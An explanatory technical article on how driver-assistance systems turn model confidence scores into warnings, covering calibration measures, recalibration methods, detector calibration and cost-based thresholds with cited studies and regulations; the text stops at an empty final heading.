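# Confidence thresholds and calibration for AI warnings and advice to drivers

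## How a model's score becomes a warning or a piece of advice

A confidence threshold in a driver-assistance system is a numerical cut-off that determines whether a model's output reaches the driver. The models process camera images, radar echoes or steering signals, and drivers receive the outputs as chimes, icons, seat vibrations or spoken sentences. These systems are now common. For example, *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in lane keeping assist from 1.4% of US vehicles in model year 2015 to 86.3% in model year 2023.

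Each output carries a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, that represents how likely the output is to be right. The scores are well calibrated if they match how often outputs are right over many cases, so that about 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are right. A gate compares the score with the threshold and then lets the output through, blocks it or replaces it. If the scores are badly calibrated, the gate can fail without anyone noticing. *Calibrated and Resource-Aware Super-Resolution for Reliable Driver Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes a case in which a driver-monitoring system classifies a drowsy driver as driving normally and gives that output a high confidence score. A gate that stops only low-scoring outputs would let this error through.

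### Warnings, displays and advice

Some warnings concern the road, such as forward-collision and lane-departure warnings, while others concern the driver, such as drowsiness and distraction warnings. According to the *openpilot Documentation*, openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, gives both kinds of road warning and uses a cabin camera to alert distracted and sleeping drivers.

European law specifies when some of these warnings must be given. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires a drowsiness warning at level 8 of the nine-level Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, defined as "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". The system infers sleepiness mainly from steering and lane position. For distraction, the Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) limit looking down into the cabin to 6 seconds at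 speeds from 20 km/h and 3.5 seconds from 50 km/h.

A speed-limit display depends on map data and a camera that recognises signs (European Transport Safety Council, *Euro NCAP*). Takeover requests are used in cars with more automation. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2021) describes the six-level scheme of the engineering body SAE, in which the driver is responsible for the driving at Levels 0 to 2. At Level 3 the car drives itself under some conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over on request. Voice assistants answer questions and offer advice in free-form speech.

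Each of these functions can give a warning when none is needed, which is a false alarm, or fail to give one when it is needed, which is a miss.

| Function | A false alarm | A miss |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-collision warning | A chime for a parked car on the outside of a bend | No chime as the gap to a braking car closes |
| Lane-departure warning | A buzz over an old road-works marking | No buzz as the car drifts across a worn line |
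| Drowsiness warning | A "take a break" icon for an alert driver on a rough road | Nothing while the driver fights sleep |
| Distraction warning | An alert to a driver whose eyes are on the road | Nothing during a long look at a phone |
| Speed-limit display | 50 on the screen where the limit is 80 | 80 on the screen where the limit is 50 |
| Takeover request | A request where the automation could have carried on | No request before the automation reaches its limit |
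| Voice assistant | Advice to stop when the car is fine | No mention of a fault the driver asked about |

Unlike the other systems, the speed-limit display has no natural silent state, because it usually shows a number. A wrong number is a false alarm if it is too low and a miss if it is too high.

### From eyelid to alarm

Halin and colleagues divide driver monitoring into two steps. The first is to characterise the driver's state, for example by using a camera near the steering wheel to check whether the driver's eyes are closed. The second is to decide what to do about that state. They add that the literature deals almost exclusively with the first step. The gate and everything after it belong to the second.

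The camera delivers a frame, and software locates the eye in it. A simple method, which *Vision-Based Driver Drowsiness Monitoring* (2025) describes, places six points around each eye: p1 and p4 at the corners, p2 and p3 on the upper lid, p6 and p5 below them on the lower lid. The raw score is the eye aspect ratio:

EAR = (‖p2 − p6‖ + ‖p3 − p5‖) / (2 ‖p1 − p4‖)

The eye aspect ratio is the average height of the eye opening divided by its width. If the lids are 6 pixels apart at both points where the height is measured and the eye is 20 pixels wide, the ratio is 6/20, or 0.30. It falls towards zero as the lids close. Typical cut-offs lie between 0.15 and 0.25, and developers find them by trial for each camera and group of drivers.

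The ratio is a measurement, not yet a probability, and the same value means different things on different faces. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), the rulebook of a European consumer safety-rating programme, requires monitoring to work for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 millimetres. For a fully open eye 30 millimetres wide, that gives a ratio of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. A driver at the narrow end would therefore have a ratio within the usual range of cut-offs while wide awake. Ersoy, Tatar and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification*, set the cut-off for each driver before the drive, which improved detection accuracy by 2–3% over fixed values. A neural network they trained on eye images classified the state of the eye correctly 99.1% of the time.

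A neural network outputs a score in the form of a probability, such as 0.9 for "closed". The score is an accurate probability if about 90% of the images that receive it show closed eyes. If only 70% do, engineers can use labelled images to fit a correction, called a calibration map, that turns 0.9 into 0.7. The same kind of map can turn an eye aspect ratio into a probability.

The system then compares the score with a threshold. It usually also applies a persistence rule, which requires the score to stay above the threshold for a set time or number of frames before a warning goes out. *Driver Safety Development Real Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System* (2020) describes both steps. Its network processes six images a second, and a voice alarm sounds if the probability of closed eyes exceeds 50% for 12 successive images, which takes two seconds. Blinks last 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, so the persistence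 rule filters them out. *Development of Low-Cost Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System using Eye Centre Tracking* (2026) describes a system that smooths the signal with a moving average over 300 frames, or ten seconds at 30 frames a second, before it starts counting toward a warning.

The earlier design's 50% threshold gives each image the likelier of the two labels. That is sensible if a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, but missing a sleeping driver is worse than a false alarm.

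The last step is choosing the sound or display, which depends on how serious the driver's state is. Euro NCAP classes an eye closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep, three seconds or more as sleep, and six or more as one sign of an unresponsive driver. Warnings for microsleep and sleep must seem more urgent than a distraction warning.

### Counting right and wrong warnings

To illustrate the terms with invented figures, suppose the eye camera classifies 10,000 two-second stretches of driving, about five and a half hours in total. In 100 of them, the driver's eyes are actually closed throughout.

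| | Eyes closed | Eyes open or blinking |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 correct warnings | 198 false alarms |
| No warning | 10 misses | 9,702 correct silences |

The miss rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%, and the false-alarm rate is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Together, these two rates are the operating point. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both at once requires a better model or better data.

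Precision is the share of warnings that were warranted, here 90 out of 288, or 31%. The detector is right in almost 98% of its judgements, yet most of its warnings are unwarranted because the base rate, the share of all judged moments in which the situation occurs, is only 1%. If eyes were closed in 5% of the stretches, the same camera at the same operating point would have a precision of 70%. At 0.1%, its precision would fall to about 4%.

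Base rates in ordinary driving are likely to be unfavourably low. *Automatic detection of microsleep episodes with deep learning* (2020) used recordings of 76 patients with excessive daytime sleepiness during a test of their ability to stay awake. Even in these patients, microsleeps filled only 5 to 8% of the time.

It is also hard to tell from a rate how often a driver will get false alarms. In the example, a false-alarm rate of only 2% means about 36 false alarms an hour. *TriDrive* (2026), a model that combines driver, vehicle and road data, therefore reports one of its operating points as ten alerts an hour.

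The EU drowsiness regulation defines the same four cells of the table, but its numerical pass mark uses only the left-hand column. It includes a general instruction to manufacturers to avoid or minimise errors, but no numerical limit on false alarms. A system can pass with an average sensitivity (the share of drowsy events that produce a warning) above 40%, so it can miss more than half of those events. The Commission's stated reason is that the technology is still immature and the measurement indirect.

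### How probable is the hazard, and how reliable is the model?

So far the gate has used one number, the probability that the eyes are closed. Often it also has to use that number for a second purpose, which makes confidence gates confusing.

Suppose the network outputs a probability of 0.03 that the driver's eyes are closed. The model's label is then "open", with a confidence of 0.97. If the face is well lit, the system is right not to warn. If the driver then puts on dark sunglasses that block the camera's light, the network still outputs a probability, and it may again be 0.03, but it is now based on the appearance of the lenses. The model has become unreliable on this input, and this can't be detected from the probability alone.

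Good calibration doesn't remove the problem, because calibration describes a group of images as a whole. Suppose 1,000 images each get a score of 0.03 for closed eyes, and the driver's eyes are closed in 30 of them. The score is perfectly calibrated for that group. But suppose the driver wears sunglasses in 100 of those images, and 12 of the 30 closed-eye images are among them. The driver's eyes are then closed in 12% of the images with sunglasses and in 2% of the other 900, which contain the remaining 18.

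The two questions need different gates. A hazard gate gives a warning when the probability of danger is high enough and otherwise stays silent, which is appropriate when danger is unlikely. A reliability gate checks whether the model's output is reliable enough to use for this input. If it isn't, the model should abstain, which means withholding its normal output. Silence is one possible fallback, but often a poor one, because drivers can easily take it to mean that all is well. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model does not abstain. If sunglasses cause the eye camera to abstain on 500 of its 10,000 stretches, coverage is 95%.

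*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) applies this separation to a driver monitor. A small, fast model combines cabin video with heart rate and skin conductance and outputs the probability that the driver is under high demand. A second model, the gate, estimates the probability that the fast model's answer is correct. Its inputs include the fast model's confidence, the quality of the physiological signals, and whether the prediction changes when the physiological data are left out. The system accepts the answer if the gate's estimate is above a threshold; otherwise, it can withhold the answer and warn as a precaution. Undetected high-demand cases fell from 17.37% to about 5%, but some precautionary warnings go to drivers who were coping well.

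Simpler designs also separate whether the driver is distracted from how well the system can tell. In openpilot's test code, which the software company Qodo reproduces on its site, "face detected", "distracted" and "model uncertain" are separate inputs, and there are separate timers for a distracted driver and one the system can't see. Euro NCAP likewise requires the car to notify the driver within ten seconds if very dark sunglasses disable the monitoring. The EU distraction rules are less strict about a face with too few detectable features. The manufacturer may show a notice on the display or just explain the limitation in writing.

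The lane-keeping study by Yang and colleagues provides rare evidence from production cars of how well reliability notices work on the road. It examines the dashboard symbol that shows whether the system detects the lane markings, using 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers. Nobody can label every second as "markings visible" or "not visible", so the researchers compared the symbol with the confidence of an independent camera system and with the driver's steering, and estimated the true state statistically from the pattern of agreement among the three.

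By that estimate, the markings were hard to perceive in 13% of the seconds, and the symbol showed "not detected" in only 47% of those. It also showed "not detected" in 16% of the remaining seconds, so its precision was 30%. The 95% interval for the 47% figure is wide, from 34% to 62%, and the method assumes that errors in the three signals are independent. The recordings come from a collection of difficult driving, and the researchers note that precision would be lower in routine driving. The practical finding also has support outside the statistical model. In half of the episodes in which the independent camera's confidence stayed low for two seconds or more, the symbol never changed. In those episodes, when the driver was leaving the steering to the system, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more over the next three seconds than when both sources indicated a visible lane.

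### A person at the end of the chain

Automatic braking uses the same kinds of score and faces the same two errors. In *Data-Driven Confidence Model for ADAS Object Detection*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe the trade-off between missed objects, which can cause accidents, and false detections, which cause unnecessary braking, or "ghost braking". They vary the threshold by region around the car. Once a score passes the threshold, the car brakes. Software in a driverless car can likewise respond to an uncertain detection by slowing down, without anyone on board having to interpret it.

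A driver needs time to hear a warning, understand it and act, and the threshold has to allow for this. Euro NCAP requires collision warning or emergency braking to trigger at least 200 milliseconds earlier for a distracted or impaired driver than for an attentive one. At 100 km/h the car covers about five and a half metres in 200 milliseconds. The right moment for a collision warning therefore depends partly on the output of the eye camera, so an error in the model that judges the driver's state shifts the timing of the warning.

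The driver may also not respond at all. Across the 13 production models, drivers made a hard steering input 1.65 times as often after a "not detected" symbol as after a "detected" one, but this was because they were following the road. Allowing for the steering that the road required reduced the ratio to 0.83, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

Repeated nuisance alerts also make a signal less credible, as Yang and colleagues note from earlier research, and some drivers then discount it or switch the function off. A false alarm can therefore lead a driver to ignore a later, correct warning, which the system's log still records as a success.

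## Measuring and correcting calibration

Engineers check a model's calibration on labelled recordings not used in training, and neural networks are usually overconfident. *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?* (Roitberg, Peng and colleagues, 2022) attributes this mainly to overfitting. Training labels are all 0 or 1, and a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. After that, it can reduce its training loss only by moving its scores closer to 0 and 1. It makes more mistakes on new recordings, but its scores stay extreme.

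### Measuring the gap

Calibration is usually shown with a reliability diagram, which divides confidence scores from 0 to 1 into bins, often ten, and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against their average confidence. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

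ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, acc_b is the share of predictions in the bin that were right, and conf_b is their average confidence. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, each bin holds half the predictions, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

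Two older measures need no bins. If p_i is the confidence of prediction i, and y_i is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong, then:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Negative log-likelihood = −(1/N) Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood. They differ mostly in how they treat confident mistakes. A wrong prediction adds 0.81 to the Brier sum at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.98 at 0.99. The log-likelihood penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, and it grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1. With more than two classes, the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all of them. Roitberg and colleagues warn that it is insensitive to rare classes, which is a problem in driver monitoring because the rare behaviours are often the distracting ones.

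Unlike ECE, the Brier score and the log-likelihood penalty also reward a model for telling right predictions from wrong ones. In the example, the Brier score is 0.245 and the penalty is 0.72. Replacing every score of 0.9 with 0.7 reduces the ECE to zero, but the Brier score falls only to 0.225 and the penalty to 0.64. Giving all 200 predictions a score of 0.65, the overall accuracy, also produces an ECE of zero, with a Brier score of 0.228 and a penalty of 0.65. The corrected model is therefore barely more informative than a constant score, which the ECE can't show because it is zero for both.

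### Errors near the threshold

A gate only checks whether a score is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.02 that should have been 0.04 leads to the same decision. But expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin by its number of predictions. Nearly all driving is uneventful, so nearly all of a warning system's predictions are far from the threshold, and the bins there get nearly all the weight.

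Suppose a hazard model scores 10,000 moments. For 9,700 of them, the scores are around 0.01 and well calibrated. The other 300 score about 0.55, but a hazard is present in 75 of them, or 25%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is very low, at 0.03 × 0.30, or 0.009. But if the system warns the driver whenever the score is above 0.5, it gives 300 warnings. Only 75 of them are warranted, rather than the 165 expected from the scores.

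Binning can also hide calibration errors completely. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 100 predictions at 0.82, of which 92 are right, and 100 at 0.88, of which 78 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. But a confidence threshold of 0.85 would pass the less accurate predictions and block the more accurate ones.

Narrow bins around the threshold help, but they need a lot of data. If the true accuracy in a bin is 80%, the accuracy measured on a sample of 50 predictions will typically fall between 69% and 91%. Narrowing that range to within three points of the true accuracy takes about 700 labelled examples in that bin. A small test set also inflates the ECE, because the formula takes absolute values, so chance deviations in different bins can't cancel out.

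### Five ways to correct the scores

The common corrections leave the trained model alone and differ in the calibration map that engineers fit to a separate set of labelled examples.

The simplest correction method is temperature scaling. A binary classifier produces a number called a logit, z, and turns it into a probability with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Temperature scaling divides z by a constant T, the temperature, chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on the calibration examples. A logit of 3 gives a probability of 0.95. At a temperature of 2, the logit becomes 1.5 and the probability 0.82, so a gate at 0.9 that used to pass this output now blocks it. Because T is the only number to fit, a few hundred examples are often enough, provided they include some mistakes. However, a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature, so the method can't correct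 a model whose probabilities are all too high.

Platt scaling fits an offset as well as a slope, using σ(az + b). It therefore suits a model trained on as many closed eyes as open ones, which will overestimate how often eyes are closed on the road. It needs only slightly more data than temperature scaling, but it fails if low and high scores need different kinds of correction.

Beta calibration uses three parameters to convert a raw probability p into σ(a ln p + b ln(1 − p) + c). Setting a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0 leaves p unchanged, and adjusting a and b independently stretches the low and high scores by different amounts. The curve is still smooth, so it can't correct an error confined to a narrow range of scores. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have to be moved slightly inwards first because the logarithm of zero is infinite.

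Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower corrected one. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the calibration examples. The standard algorithm sorts the examples by score and averages the labels of neighbours that are in the wrong order. With scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 and labels of 0, 1, 0 and 1, the middle two are out of order, so both get 0.5, and the corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The method can fit almost any distortion, but in this example it raises a score of 0.8 to 1 based on a single observation. As a rough rule, it needs at least a thousand examples. Frames from a single drive resemble one another, so a thousand of them provide much less information than a thousand independent examples.

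Venn-ABERS prediction uses isotonic regression to produce an interval of probabilities. For each new score, it fits the step function twice, adding the new case to the calibration set first with the label 0 and then with the label 1. The two results, p0 and p1, are the ends of the interval. When the gate needs a single probability, the formula p1 / (1 − p0 + p1) combines them, so an interval from 0.6 to 0.8 becomes 0.67. The interval is wide where calibration examples are scarce, which is useful to know near a threshold. The method has a mathematical guarantee, but only for independent examples from a single distribution. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, point out that successive frames of driving break that assumption. A narrow interval also doesn't rule out the sunglasses problem, because the method uses only the score.

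### Same ranking, same operating points

In the binary example, a raw score of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of 2.2. Dividing by a temperature of 2 gives 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. A threshold of 0.75 on the corrected scores therefore passes the same outputs as a threshold of 0.9 on the raw scores, with the same false alarms and misses.

Any strictly increasing correction preserves the ranking of the model's outputs, so a threshold can still divide them in every way it could before. If the developers choose their threshold by counting false alarms on recorded drives, recalibrating beforehand won't change any warnings. But recalibration lets them derive the threshold of 0.75 from the relative harm of false alarms and misses instead of finding it by trial. They can also keep that threshold when a software update replaces the model, as long as they recalibrate the new one.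 To get fewer false alarms at the same miss rate, they need a model that ranks better.

In the extreme case, a model gives the same output every time. If it always outputs 0.01 in the eye-camera example, where the base rate is 1%, it is perfectly calibrated, but whatever the threshold, it will warn either always or never.

Isotonic regression fits a function with flat steps, which give many different raw scores the same corrected value. This leaves fewer distinct confidence thresholds to choose from than the raw scores did.

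Temperature scaling with many classes is another, less obvious exception. It never changes which class ranks highest for an input, but it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Suppose a model chooses among 34 driver activities. On one clip, the top activity leads its only serious rival by 2 logits, and its confidence is 0.88. On another, the top activity leads all 33 rivals by 6 logits, and its confidence is 0.92. At temperature 2, the confidences are 0.73 and 0.38. The second falls further because the small probabilities of all 33 rivals have grown. A gate that compares the top score with a threshold could then pass the first clip and block the second, which may make its decisions better or worse.

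### CARING: a temperature for each clip

Roitberg and colleagues deliberately allow the ranking to change. Their method, Calibrated Action Recognition with Input Guidance (CARING), trains a small second network to choose a temperature for each video clip. This second network takes as input the main network's internal representation of the clip, which may reflect problems such as visible noise. The temperature is always at least 1, so CARING can reduce confidence but never increase it.

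The researchers tested it on Drive&Act, a collection of in-car recordings labelled with 34 activities. The classes are very uneven, with 2,797 examples of sitting still and 19 of taking a laptop from a backpack. The recordings cover both manual and automated driving, which is why laptops appear at all. Two video networks, P3D and I3D, classified clips of 64 frames. The researchers then froze them and fitted the corrections on validation data. These are the calibration errors on the test data:

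| ECE | Raw | Temperature scaling | CARING |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3D, all activities | 21.09% | 6.41% | 5.26% |
| I3D, all activities | 15.97% | 8.55% | 6.02% |
| I3D, rarer half of activities | 43.32% | 32.38% | 23.60% |
| I3D, face camera, all activities | 23.50% | 6.81% | 9.87% |

The results in the first three rows come from an infrared camera that films the driver from the front and above. Most of the improvement across all activities comes from the single temperature, which takes almost no computation, and CARING improves calibration by a further one to two and a half points.

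Temperature scaling had a lower error than CARING on the test data from the face camera, whose view is the closest to that of many production driver monitors. CARING had the lower error on the validation data (4.63% against 6.78%), but it was fitted on that data. Its calibration network seems to have overfitted, as the main network had.

The figures for individual activities are worse. I3D never recognised "opening backpack", yet its average confidence on those clips was 98.8%, and still 82.7% after CARING. Recalibration can't fix all of this overconfidence, because the study groups clips by what the driver was really doing, which is information the car doesn't have. A model can be well calibrated on average and still misclassify every clip of one activity. For example, a model that outputs "taking laptop" at 0.9 and is right nine times in ten is calibrated, even if the remaining clips all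 show a driver opening a backpack.

### Predicting lane changes

Kılınç and colleagues compared isotonic regression, beta calibration and Venn-ABERS on the same task. Their study concerns automated vehicles predicting what nearby human drivers will do, but the calibration step would be the same in a car that warns its driver. The data are drone recordings of motorway traffic in sunny weather. The system uses speeds, accelerations and gaps to estimate, 25 times a second, the probability that a vehicle will keep its lane, move left or move right within the next four seconds.

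The researchers tried two statistical models in this system. A Gaussian mixture describes the typical measurements for each intention as overlapping bell curves, and gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They set aside 15% of the data for fitting the corrections and another 15% for evaluation. The ECE below is for whether the vehicle changes lane at all, while accuracy is the average over the three outcomes.

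| | Mixture: ECE | Mixture: accuracy | Boosting: ECE | Boosting: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.093 | 89.8% | 0.056 | 94.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.036 | 89.4% | 0.022 | 95.0% |
| Beta calibration | 0.054 | 89.2% | 0.031 | 94.9% |
| Venn-ABERS | 0.041 | 89.4% | 0.034 | 95.2% |

Accuracy changes slightly because each of the three outcomes is corrected separately, which sometimes changes which one is most probable. Every method reduced the calibration error, and isotonic regression reduced it most for both models.

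The ranking of the methods is less certain than the improvement. Each evaluation used about 480 moments, and the researchers averaged three such samples. With 480 moments in ten bins, perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly over the range would have an ECE of about 0.045 by chance alone. The noise is smaller when most scores are close to 0 or 1, as they tend to be in an accurate model, but the difference between 0.022 and 0.034 is still weak evidence that one method is better.

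The boosting model's low overall ECE, which is an average, also hides a large error for scores between 0.2 and 0.4, where lane changes were far more frequent than predicted. A threshold in that range would withhold warnings based on probabilities that are much too low.

The researchers balanced the three outcomes, so two-thirds of the evaluation moments came before a lane change. If lane changes followed only 5% of moments on the road and nothing else differed, a score of 0.9 calibrated on the balanced set would correspond to a probability of about 0.19. Anyone using these scores in a car would have to correct for the difference in lane-change frequency before choosing a threshold.

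### Object detectors

Forward-collision and pedestrian warnings usually begin with an object detector, which draws boxes on the image and gives each a label and a score. ECE doesn't transfer directly from image classifiers to detectors. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) explains, for microscopy, that a classifier makes one prediction per image while a detector can make hundreds, so it is natural to sort the boxes, rather than the images, into bins.

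It is also less clear when a detection counts as correct. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect fit has an IoU of 1, and a box with the correct label usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Detection ECE (D-ECE) applies the ECE formula to boxes, with precision in place of accuracy. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) bins boxes by horizontal and vertical position, width and height as well as confidence, since a detector may be well calibrated for large cars in the centre of the image and badly for small ones at the edge. Five bins for each of these five quantities make 3,125 cells, so most will hold little data.

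In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) object that D-ECE ignores how well a box fits. In one of their street scenes, the boxes around two cars have IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. With a cut-off of 0.5, D-ECE is lowest if their confidence scores are 1 and 0, although both boxes have found a car. The fit matters for a collision warning if the software estimates distance from the position or size of the box. An alternative, localisation-aware ECE (LaECE), compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes, and averages over classes so that the most common class doesn't dominate. Kuzucu and colleagues also drop the 0.5 cut-off, so the ideal scores for the two cars are 0.74 and 0.48.

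Neither D-ECE nor LaECE counts objects that the detector missed, which is a serious omission for a warning system. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) also lists this gap for LaECE. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024) varied the confidence threshold of four detectors from 0 to 1 to find the value with the lowest calibration error. Both measures were lowest close to 1, where almost no boxes remain and nearly all of those are correct. A pedestrian warning system tuned this way would hardly ever warn the driver.

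For each real object, object-level calibration error averages the confidence scores of the predicted boxes that overlap it sufficiently, then computes a Brier score from that average. An object with no such box gets a penalty of 1. The error was lowest at a confidence threshold of about 0.3 for one detector and about 0.5 for another, so a threshold copied from one model to another may be badly off.

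Park and colleagues also found a reason to distrust low scores from these detectors, known as detection transformers. Training teaches them to give one box per object a meaningful score and to push the scores of duplicates towards zero, even when the duplicates fit well. A "person" box with a low score may therefore be a doubtful shape on a billboard or a duplicate box around an obvious pedestrian. The scores of the main boxes aren't plain probabilities either, because training typically gives background errors a tenth of the weight of object errors. With that weighting, the researchers' formula gives a best score of P / (P + 0.1(1 − P)) for a box with probability P of being matched to the object. When P is 0.5, the best score is 0.91.

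Correcting a detector's scores after training works well if the calibration data match the task. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression to reduce a detector's D-ECE from 12.8% to 1.3%. Cal-DETR, which builds calibration into training, reached 8.7%. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted the isotonic correction on a different photo collection, the error was 14.2%, worse than with no correction. The drivers and roads a system encounters can likewise differ from its calibration data.

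They also found that earlier comparisons had undertrained the baseline. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, longer training on larger images cut the uncorrected detector's D-ECE from 13.8% to 2.9% and improved its detection accuracy. Cal-DETR, trained the same way, had a D-ECE of 4.0%. It therefore makes sense to finish a road detector's ordinary training before adding a calibration loss.

A system that measures distance also needs calibrated uncertainty for its measurements. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) evaluates detectors that place 3D boxes around objects and attach an uncertainty to each measurement. It checks, for example, whether 90% intervals for the distance to the car ahead contain the true distance 90% of the time. A detector can have well-calibrated "car" scores but badly calibrated distances, and a collision warning depends on both.

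Rescaling can't fix a bad definition of a correct detection, however. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) makes this argument for infrared images from drones, in which people are only a few pixels across. If a box 4 pixels wide is 2 pixels off to the side, its IoU is 0.33 and it counts as wrong. The same shift leaves a box 40 pixels wide with an IoU of 0.90. A method that calibrates during training uses these labels, so it is trained to treat a correctly detected person as an error. The paper describes IoU as stable for cameras mounted on vehicles, though the same arithmetic applies to a pedestrian far enough away to be only a few pixels wide.

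## Setting a threshold from costs, base rates and alarm budgets

When a score is a calibrated probability, engineers can calculate the threshold from the harm that each kind of error does. Let p be the probability that a situation calls for a warning, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Suppose for now that correct warnings and correct silences cost nothing. A warning is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) C_FA. Silence is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p C_miss. Warning is the cheaper choice when

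(1 − p) C_FA < p C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the system should warn even when there is an almost 98% chance that nothing is wrong. This is much lower than the 0.5 or 0.8 that might seem intuitive. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.8 only if a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss.

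Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general rule in which correct decisions can have costs too:

threshold = (C_FA − C_silence) / (C_FA − C_silence + C_miss − C_hit)

Here C_silence is the cost of a correct silence, C_hit is the cost of a correct warning, and C_miss − C_hit is the saving from a warning. Suppose a collision costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. If a warning prevents half of the collisions, it saves an average of 50 times the cost of a false alarm, and the threshold is again 0.02. If the driver is already watching the hazard and a warning would prevent only 5% of collisions, the average saving falls to 5 times that cost, and the threshold rises to 1/6, or 0.17. This is a reason to design cars that track the driver's gaze to warn a distracted driver on weaker evidence than an attentive one.

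A warning also helps less the later it comes, although waiting makes the system more certain. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, writes that an earlier forward-collision warning gives the driver more time to avoid the hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary, partly because the situation may still resolve itself.

A system that can also abstain has a third option with its own cost, which Chow's reject rule adds to the comparison.

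### Who chooses the costs

The manufacturer largely chooses the confidence threshold. Even where the law defines what triggers a warning, as it does for distraction warnings, someone still has to decide how probable it must be, based on the camera images, that the driver is looking down. It is hard to agree on how to weigh false alarms against missed warnings because the driver puts up with the false alarms, while the person injured after a missed warning may be a pedestrian.

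In *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, written for the US Department of Transportation, Nadler, Young and Fisher compare three settings of a pedestrian warning for bus drivers, using an example with ten real threats over 100 miles. They assume that hitting a pedestrian costs $2 million and that the probability of hitting one is 0.1% after a correct warning, 10% after a miss and 1% after a false alarm.

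| Setting | Correct warnings | Misses | False alarms | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive | 8 | 2 | 2 | $456,000 |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 3 | $278,000 |
| Most sensitive | 9.9 | 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 |

The middle setting is the cheapest, but that depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of false alarms lead to a strike. If only 0.1% did, the three costs would be $420,000, $224,000 and $79,800, and the most sensitive setting would be the cheapest by a wide margin. These figures are illustrative, and Nadler and colleagues say that further experiments are needed to find the real values. The values would also differ between vehicles. For example, hard braking after a false alarm can injure standing passengers on a bus, which is not a concern in a car.

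Another difficulty is that the costs depend on the threshold itself, because drivers adapt to the system. In a second example, Nadler and colleagues compare a warning three seconds before impact, which catches 18 of 20 threats, with one two seconds before, which catches 12. A driver who pays attention two-thirds of the time in both cases responds to 16.7 threats with the earlier warning and 15.5 with the later one. But if the later warning's lower reliability makes the driver attentive 90% of the time, the driver responds to about 18, despite the extra misses. The cost of a false alarm can also rise as false alarms become more common. In a simulator study by Cummings, Kilgore and colleagues (2007), *Effects of Single versus Multiple Warnings on Driver Performance*, drivers correctly ignored 98% of false alarms when a quarter of the alarms were false, but only 61% when three-quarters were.

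Designers must also decide what counts as a false alarm. Nadler and colleagues count a warning about a pedestrian the driver has already seen as correct, because the driver understands why it sounded. A designer who counted it as false would get different error rates from the same recordings and would probably choose a higher threshold.

Even when designers agree on the costs, they can combine them wrongly, and Elkan warns against measuring them from different baselines. For example, a designer might assign a miss the full cost of a collision, 100, and also credit a correct warning with a saving of 100. This counts the same collision twice and, if a false alarm costs 1, roughly halves the threshold from 1/101 to 1/201.

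### When hazards are rare

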